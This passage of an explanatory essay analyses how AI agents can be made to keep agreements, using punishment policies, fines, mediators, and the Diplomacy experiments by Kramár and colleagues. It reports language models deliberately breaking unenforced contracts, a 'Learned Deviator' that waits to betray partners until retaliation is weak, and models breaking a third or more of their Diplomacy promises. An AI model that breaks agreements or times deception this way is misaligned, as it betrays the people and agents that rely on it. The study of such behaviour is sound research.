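The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the sum so that earning 70 every day gives an average of 70. The discount factor $\gamma$ can represent impatience or the probability that the arrangement lasts another day.

If fleet 2 takes $n$ days to detect the cheating and then punishes it permanently, fleet 1's average is

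$$95(1-\gamma^n) + 20\gamma^n.$$

Complying gives 70, which is at least as good if $\gamma^n \ge 1/3$. So the discount factor has to be at least 1/3 if detection takes one day, and at least about 0.80 if it takes five. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat works if detection takes at most 21 days.

So far, fleet 2 has never punished by mistake. Suppose that it wrongly detects a deviation on 5% of days and that the discount factor is 0.95. Under permanent punishment, an honest fleet 1's average $v$ satisfies

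$$v = 0.05 \times 70 + 0.95\,(0.95\,v + 0.05 \times 20),$$

which gives about 46. False alarms have therefore destroyed nearly half of the 50 points a day that fleet 1 gained from the agreement. After 60 days, there is only about a 5% chance that the firms are still cooperating.

If the punishment lasts five days and both fleets then return to B, the 20 in the equation becomes

$$w = 20(1-0.95^5) + 0.95^5\,v,$$

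and $v$ rises to about 61. Five days are still enough to deter cheating. If fleet 1 cheats once and fleet 2 always catches it by the next day, its average is $0.05 \times 95 + 0.95\,w$, or about 54.

In practice, fleet 2 will miss some deviations. A longer punishment can make up for this, because a fleet then loses more when it is caught. The table shows how often fleet 2 has to catch a deviation by the next day to make cheating unprofitable.

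| Length of punishment | Average for an honest fleet 1 | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 68 | 60% |
| 5 days | 61 | 19% |
| 20 days | 51 | 12% |
| Permanent | 46 | 10% |

If detection is reliable, one day of punishment is enough. Permanent punishment is worth considering only if fleet 2 catches very few deviations, and even then the firms would probably do better to buy another camera.

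### Why severe punishments are dangerous

A punishment policy can also do more than withdraw cooperation. The most extreme version in Clifton's sketch minimises the best payoff that the other agent can get:

$$\pi_1^{D} = \arg\min_{\pi_1}\max_{\pi_2} V_2(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

If both agents use this punishment permanently and can see each other's observations and actions, they detect every deviation, and their policies form a Nash equilibrium. Clifton nevertheless considers grim trigger an extremely dangerous way to promote cooperation, and notes that it does badly in studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggests training more forgiving punishment policies and choosing among them at random, so that the other agent can't easily exploit them.

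At the bay, fleet 2 could apply the extreme punishment by blocking the entrance, which would reduce fleet 1's earnings from 20 to 0 points a day. If deviations are detected after one day, this lowers the discount factor needed for compliance from 0.33 to 0.26. But if punishment is permanent and the daily rate of false alarms is 5%, it also lowers the honest fleet's average earnings from 46 to 36 points a day. At a discount factor of 0.95, the firms don't need the extreme punishment because the weaker threat already works.

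Blocking the entrance is also less credible than abandoning B, because a fleet that blocks gives up its own deliveries to hurt the other. If fleet 2 abandons B and both fleets push in, neither gains by giving way on its own, so fleet 2 has no reason to stop. Even this milder punishment cuts firm 2's earnings from 50 a day to 10. Both firms would gain by ending it early, and if fleet 1 expects this, the threat deters it less. The temptation to end it early is smaller with a five-day punishment than with a permanent one.

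If a deterrent works perfectly, neither fleet ever cheats, so every alarm is false and both firms know it. They still have to carry out the punishment, because otherwise a fleet could cheat and blame the alarm on an error. Edward Green and Robert Porter described this problem in 1984 for cartels whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A fall in demand looks like cheating, so the members have to start a price war even if nobody has cheated.

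One punishment can also trigger another. If fleet 1 raises a false alarm and starts pushing in, fleet 2 may, under its own rule, treat this as a new deviation and start its own punishment. The figures for five-day punishment assume that the fleets stop and resume together. To do this, they could announce every alarm and agree that nothing either fleet does during a punishment counts as a deviation.

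### Contracts that the agents have to keep themselves

Agents built on language models can write agreements in ordinary language and may need no special training to understand them. But an agent that understands a contract may still break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol would keep contracts that nobody enforced.

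In their main setting, a customer orders meals from a caterer over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Ingredients may spoil or become more expensive. The researchers gave the models 180 prepared contracts and told them to maximise their own payoff. Some of the other parties were simple programs that kept to the contract until they saw a violation and then stopped dealing. These programs combined the first kind of switching rule with permanent punishment.

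The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of the games against these programs, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of its games as the customer, usually by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of the contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 16%. A program that always tried to comply broke 2.8%, which is a rough estimate of how many violations bad luck alone would cause.

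GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour as a customer partly fits the theory of contracts with a known end date. After the last delivery, the caterer can no longer punish the customer, so the customer loses nothing by withholding the payment. But the same theory predicts that cooperation should unravel back to the first week, and it did not. Of the weeks in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to act and the caterer had not yet broken the contract, it complied in 83%, about the rate that one missed payment in six would produce. It earned 366, compared with 344 for the complying program. The firms could reduce the temptation to withhold the last payment by making that payment small or having a third party hold it from the start.

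Difficulty does not seem to explain the violations. When supplies were uncertain, the models broke contracts about as often with a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as with a 55% chance. According to a preliminary analysis that used a language model to help classify the agents' reasoning, 94% of the customers' violations and 56% of the caterers' were deliberate. In one case, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

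The models were better at responding to violations. When the other party never performed its side, they stopped performing theirs in about 90% to 100% of the relevant games. Some were slow to stop. Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 as a caterer before it gave up on customers who never paid, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

When Sajja and colleagues told the models either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the same party again, the violation rate fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models earned less as a result, and as caterers they earned much less than the complying program. The second instruction only described future dealings, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to real ones. And an instruction from firm 2 to its own fleet gives firm 1 little assurance, because firm 2 can change it.

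The contracts could also have included milder responses to a shortfall than ending the deal, such as deducting money from the next payment or adding the missing meals to a later delivery. The models included no such clauses in the contracts they negotiated unless the researchers prompted for them. The firms should agree on these responses in advance, because a late robot is much more common than a fleet that stops cooperating altogether.

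### Contracts with an outside enforcer

A court or a jointly controlled computer can punish deviations without stopping cooperation. Suppose it charges fleet 1 a fine of 30 points for each deviation and pays the money to firm 2. If every deviation is detected by the next day, the fine outweighs the gain of 25 from cheating for a day. With a 5% rate of false alarms, an honest fleet 1 would pay about 1.5 points a day on average, compared with the 9 it loses under five-day punishment. The fine also only transfers points between the firms, whereas a punishment at the bay leaves both worse off. But firm 2 would profit from every alarm, so it should not decide whether fleet 1 has deviated.

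*CoopEval* (2026) compares four ways to support cooperation among language-model agents across four social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain at the others' expense. Without support, recent models consistently defected in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned before acting. Under two of the mechanisms, repeated play and reputation, an agent's behaviour affects how others treat it later. The other two are contracts and mediators. A mediator can act for players that hand over their decisions to it. *CoopEval* reports that all four mechanisms can improve cooperation. At the bay, the computer that controls the gate could serve as the mediator. Like the programs in a program equilibrium, it would provide assurance from the first day, whereas a reputation takes time to build.

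Enforcing a contract also requires interpreting it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares three ways to do this in a trading game where agents may be reluctant to help each other now in return for help later. The agents negotiate a contract before moving or trading. In two versions, the system turns the agreement into structured commitments, which a program enforces. In the third, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and a language model acts as judge when it has to be applied.

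A program will enforce "wait two minutes if the other fleet has a robot in the queue" even when that robot has broken down and can't enter. A judge could make an exception for the breakdown, but it could also misunderstand the contract or believe a false excuse, so it adds its own false alarms and missed deviations to those of the cameras. The firms can measure the judge's error rates before they sign by giving it records of simulated days on which they already know who deviated. If it wrongly blames an honest fleet on 5% of those days, they can set the fines accordingly or look for a better judge.

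## A complete run in the game of Diplomacy

Most of the experiments described so far cover one or two steps of Clifton's sketch. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, December 2022) covers more of them in one system. Its agents, which are game-playing neural networks that do not use language, simulate possible agreements, bargain over them, act, and respond when another agent breaks an agreement.

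The agreements are narrower than the ones Clifton had in mind. Each covers only the next turn, so the agents bargain over their next actions rather than whole policies. They also bargain during play instead of before deployment.

### The game and the silent agents

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom controls a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. In each turn, the players negotiate in private, then all reveal the orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Fixed rules determine the result, without dice.

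Every unit has the same strength, so a player usually needs two units to beat one. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of a Red unit in Burgundy and a Blue unit in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither succeeds, but if another Red unit in Picardy supports the first, Red takes Paris. Units can also support another player's units, which makes allies valuable, but the rules allow players to break any promise.

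A player has between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal combinations of orders per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess. The agents therefore can't list their options in a table the way the firms at the loading bay did.

Kramár and colleagues started with agents that could play but not communicate. Each agent has two neural networks, which learned first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success). The policy network gives the probability of each action in a position, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning from there. To choose its orders, an agent samples many candidates from the policy network, simulates what the other players might do, and picks the candidate that gives it the best average chance of winning.

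The negotiating agents use the same networks and choose their orders in the same way, except that they can make contracts first. The networks also stay fixed throughout. Differences in how often the agents win therefore come from the contracts and from how the agents treat them.

### Contracts and simulated turns

A contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair $D = (R_i, R_j)$, where $R_i$ is the set of actions that player $i$ may still take next turn. The contract can rule out a few actions or all but one. To simulate a player who keeps the contract, an agent removes the forbidden actions from that player's policy and rescales the rest:

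$$\pi_i^{D}(s,a) = \frac{\pi_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a' \in R_i}\pi_i(s,a')} \quad \text{for } a \in R_i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For example, if a player would choose three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the contract forbids the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

The agent then samples $M$ sets of orders for all seven players, with the two parties restricted by the contract and the other five unrestricted. It works out the position that each set leads to and averages the value network's estimates:

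$$\hat V_i^D(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_i\big(T(s, \mathbf{a}^m)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^m$ is one set of orders, and $T$ applies the rules of the game to it. The simulation covers only one turn, and the value network estimates how the rest of the game will turn out.

### Two ways to reach an agreement

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, only one contract is possible between any two players. In the experiments it was a peace contract, under which neither player may move into provinces the other occupies, enter or hold supply centres the other owns, or help anyone else do so. Each agent estimates its chance of winning with and without the contract, and proposes peace if that chance is higher with it. The contract takes effect if both propose it. An agent can be at peace with several others at once.

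The two estimates may differ very little, so sampling noise could easily hide the difference. To reduce the noise, the agent uses the same simulated orders for the other five players in both cases. For the two parties, it resamples only the orders that break the contract.

The Propose-Choose protocol allows far more contracts, each specifying every order that the two parties will give next turn. Each agent offers one contract to every other agent, then chooses a single contract from those it has offered or received. A contract takes effect only if both parties choose it. The agents therefore compete for partners, and an agent that makes greedy offers will probably end up without a deal.

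The agents choose these contracts by their Nash score, the product of the two players' gains. If France and Germany fail to agree, either may still make a deal with another player, so an estimate that assumes no deals would set the disagreement point too low.

### One negotiation, step by step

Suppose France is deciding what to offer Germany under Propose-Choose. The figures in this example are invented.

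1. France samples many possible sets of orders for itself and for Germany, along with likely orders for the other players. It picks the set that is best for France and the set that is best for Germany. If both countries used these without a deal, France would have a 16% chance of winning and Germany 10%.
2. France keeps a short list of promising orders for each country. Each country's list ranks orders by its own chance of winning plus a smaller weight on the other's, rescaled so that a weak country's chances are not swamped by a strong one's. Every pairing of an item from one list with an item from the other is a candidate contract.
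3. France simulates bargaining between all pairs of players to see what else each could get. It finds that Germany could raise its chance to 12% by a deal with England, while France has no better alternative. It repeats this several times because one country's best deal affects what the others can expect, and it adjusts the disagreement values only partway each time so that they don't swing back and forth.
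4. France scores the candidate contracts and offers Germany the one with the highest score. It repeats the process for the other five players.
5. Every agent looks at the contracts it has offered and received. It calculates their Nash scores, finds the best-scoring contract with each possible partner, and picks the partner whose contract gives it the highest chance of winning.
6. If France and Germany choose the same contract, both are committed to its orders for the next turn.

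The third step can change which contract France offers, as the following two candidates show.

| Contract | France's chance of winning | Germany's chance of winning | Score if Germany has no alternative | Score if Germany can get 12% from England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 22% | 13% | 6 × 3 = 18 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Y | 19% | 15% | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Without the simulated deal with England, France would offer X. Once it takes that deal into account, it offers Y, which is worth 3 points less to France but gives Germany a better reason to accept.

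Germany may calculate that a slightly different contract with France is best, because the estimates depend on random samples. Kramár and colleagues therefore let each agent indicate that it would accept either of their two offers. If both agents do this but prefer different offers, the protocol picks one at random.

### What happened when contracts were binding

Kramár and colleagues first made contracts unbreakable. They played 10,000 games with each mix of one to six negotiators and silent agents. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents. With peace contracts, they won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more potential partners.

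These ratios can be high even when negotiators gain little, because only one player can win a game of Diplomacy. If the ratio of 2.49 comes from games with six negotiators and every game has one winner, the silent agent wins about 6% of games and each negotiator about 16%. Seven equal players would each win about 14%, so the contracts cut the silent agent's win rate by more than half but raise each negotiator's only slightly. If all seven players negotiated equally well, they would win no more often on average than seven silent agents.

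An agreement at the loading bay, by contrast, can benefit both firms without hurting anyone else. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) presents a version closer to this, where players can profit from disbanding their units. Players would probably still come into conflict over how to share the gains. For instance, Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy are all interested in the same four supply centres in the Balkans.

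### What happened when agents could break them

The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts. They compared six kinds of agent, which all make contracts the same way at first.

| Agent | What it does with its contracts | How it responds if a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them | Carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores them when choosing orders | Carries on as before |
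| Conditional Deviator | Breaks them whenever it expects to gain | Carries on as before |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them | Makes no more contracts with that partner |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them | Tries to lower that partner's chance of winning |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps them until a good moment to break them | Carries on as before |

A Conditional Deviator simulates the next turn, assuming its partner will keep the contract. It compares its best orders that respect the contract with its best orders overall, and breaks the contract if doing so gives it even a slightly better chance of winning. Under Propose-Choose, the contract specifies every order the partner will give, which makes the partner easy to exploit.

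Simple Deviators won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. So being able to make agreements helped agents against silent opponents but left them seriously vulnerable to opponents that broke those agreements.

Refusing further contracts reduced this advantage considerably. In some mixtures, Binary Negotiators won more often than Conditional Deviators, but when there were few Binary Negotiators, the deviators could still win more often. Sanctioning worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

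After player $j$ breaks a contract with it, a Sanctioning Agent $i$ chooses its orders to maximise

$$V_i - \alpha V_j,$$

where $\alpha$ determines how much it cares about hurting the deviator. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose one set of orders would give the Sanctioning Agent a 14% chance of winning and the deviator 20%, while another would give them 12% and 15%. The scores are −6 and −3, so the agent picks the second and gives up 2 points to take 5 from the deviator. With a very large $\alpha$ it would ignore its own chances altogether, much like the most extreme punishment policy in Clifton's sketch.

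Both kinds of defensive agent use the simplest switching rule, which compares actions with the agreement. In Diplomacy this rule produces no errors, because everyone sees all the orders and the contract states exactly which ones are allowed. A punishment that lasts for the rest of the game is therefore much safer here than at the loading bay.

### A deviator that chooses its moment

Conditional Deviators do badly against Sanctioning Agents partly because they break contracts for tiny gains early in the game and then face many turns of punishment. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed the Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below a second threshold.

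The gain is the difference in value between the deviator's best orders overall and its best orders that respect its contracts. The measure of retaliation is the smaller of its strongest contract partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of everyone except that partner and the deviator. The first is low if the partner is too weak to do much harm, and the second is low if the partner so dominates the other players that it would probably attack the deviator anyway. Once both conditions hold, the agent behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

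The researchers tried a grid of thresholds and ran over 40,000 games for each setting. Each game had one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The best settings gave the following results.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often the deviator won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it first broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
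| Average length of the games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games it won after breaking a contract | 53.1% | 52.6% |

If every game has one winner, an advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%, or roughly one extra win in 400 games. The deviator won over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but breaking the contract may not have caused all those wins. The deviator breaks contracts when its opponents are poorly placed to retaliate, so it was probably already doing well.

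Even the small overall advantage is uncertain. With 40,000 games and one winner per game, the margin of error on the ratio would be nearly 3% either way. The thresholds were also selected as the best of many, so luck probably inflated their result. But a deviator with well-chosen thresholds should do at least as well as a Sanctioning Agent, because it can match one by setting them so high that it never breaks a contract. And a player that can win almost immediately by breaking a contract has little reason to fear punishment.

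Kramár and colleagues note that people who play Diplomacy sometimes follow the same strategy, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the game's design may reward this, in which case other settings might produce different behaviour.

### Why sanctioning was not fully stable

In these experiments, the threat to punish is credible because the researchers programmed it into the agents. Overseers who could choose their agents freely might not keep such a program. A Sanctioning Agent lowers its own chance of winning to hurt the deviator, but all the other players benefit when the deviator is weakened. Each overseer might therefore prefer to leave the punishment to others.

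If the agents learned from experience, some might stop sanctioning because it makes them win less often. Breaking contracts would then become more advantageous, and more agents would do it. With more deviators to punish, sanctioning would reduce an agent's chances of winning even further. Sanctioning Agents might also start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, whereas in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation can be fully stable.

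They suggest having the same agents play many games together, so that a betrayal at the end of one game affects the next. They also suggest reputation systems. In the study, an agent punishes only those who broke a contract with it, so a deviator can keep making contracts with players it has not yet betrayed. If the agents shared a record of broken contracts, a deviator would lose all its partners at once. But somebody would have to keep the record accurate, since a player could gain by falsely accusing a rival.

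### Conditions that made the problem easier

Kramár and colleagues show that agents can find useful agreements by sampling, even when they have far too many options to list. The study is also good evidence that simulated gains alone do not make agents keep an agreement. The Conditional Deviators had the same simulations as the honest agents, but used them to find profitable ways to break contracts.

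The study provides much less evidence about whether parties could build and accept a model. The simulator applied the actual rules of the game, so it had none of the errors about the environment that a model of a real yard would have. The agents also shared policy and value networks, so each had a very good model of how the others would choose their orders, and they could disagree about the model only through sampling noise. They all used the same bargaining formula. Their payoffs were chances of winning, which the shared network estimated for everyone, so no agent could gain by misreporting its disagreement value.

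The agents shared a value network whose estimates could be wrong, because it was trained on play without communication but used to judge positions in games full of contracts. If it undervalued positions that depend on an ally, all seven agents would make the same mistake and might reject good contracts without any disagreement. The simulations also assumed that the five players outside a contract would act without agreements of their own. This is false in most turns of a game with many negotiators, although the simulated bargaining in Propose-Choose partly corrects for it.

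A firm could still learn from how the researchers chose the Learned Deviator's thresholds. They ran many versions of a policy against a fixed set of opponents and picked the one that won most. This search for a profitable deviation before deployment is the part of the study closest to choosing a policy by simulation. It covered only one kind of deviator, with two adjustable numbers. A search over more complicated strategies might find one that gains more than 1.7%, for example by breaking a contract in a way that makes its victim too weak to retaliate.

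### Promises in ordinary language

Language models can play the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Promises made this way are less precise than Kramár and colleagues' contracts, so breaches are harder to identify. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four language models kept their promises when each played France in eight games. One instance of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders fulfilled them.

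On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between. The models broke about 60% to 78% of promises to support another player's unit or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. Kimi K2 promised more joint attacks than the others, but this explains little of its high rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's mix of promises and its own rate of breaking each kind, Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48%.

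Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models make promises they can easily keep and break the ones that would limit them most. The models may also have tried to keep some promises and failed. To support an attack, a model has to give exactly the right order, but it can stay neutral by doing nothing. In the paper's main benchmark, the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the judges counted failures to act as broken promises. In a check on 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges agreed only moderately. The true rate of deliberate betrayal could therefore be well below 35%.

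These figures are compatible with the Learned Deviator's 99.8%, because that agent faced six opponents that were certain to punish it and the researchers had tuned it over many thousands of games. Duffy and colleagues did not test sanctioning, and all four of their models date from 2025. Their results still suggest that overseers shouldn't expect a general-purpose model to keep agreements without training or a reliable penalty.

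Simulated values may also help an agent to spot a false promise before acting on it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested this on messages between human players, using the value function of Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that Meta released in 2022. Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to take action $\hat a_i$ and promises to take $\hat a_j$ in return. If $j$ secretly plans to take $a_j$ instead, then $i$ will lose

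$$U = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)$$

by trusting the promise, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s estimated future reward. The method also estimates how attractive the offer looks to $i$ and how much $j$ would gain if $i$ fell for it. A classifier then combines these three numbers with the wording of the message.

In a test on 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies, 95% of the messages that the classifier flagged were lies. This figure doesn't measure how many of the lies were flagged, so a method can score this well and still miss many of them. The language model Llama 3.1, prompted to judge the messages directly, labeled nearly half of them deceptive.

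Kramár and colleagues' honest agents sign contracts without this check. They assume that a partner will comply, and respond only after it has broken a contract. Since they share the partner's value network, they could estimate how much it would gain by breaking a proposed contract, and refuse the contracts where that gain is largest. But an agent that refused every contract its partner could gain from breaking would also turn down many that a Learned Deviator would have kept. The agent would do better to refuse only when the partner's gain is large and the agent would be too weak to retaliate.
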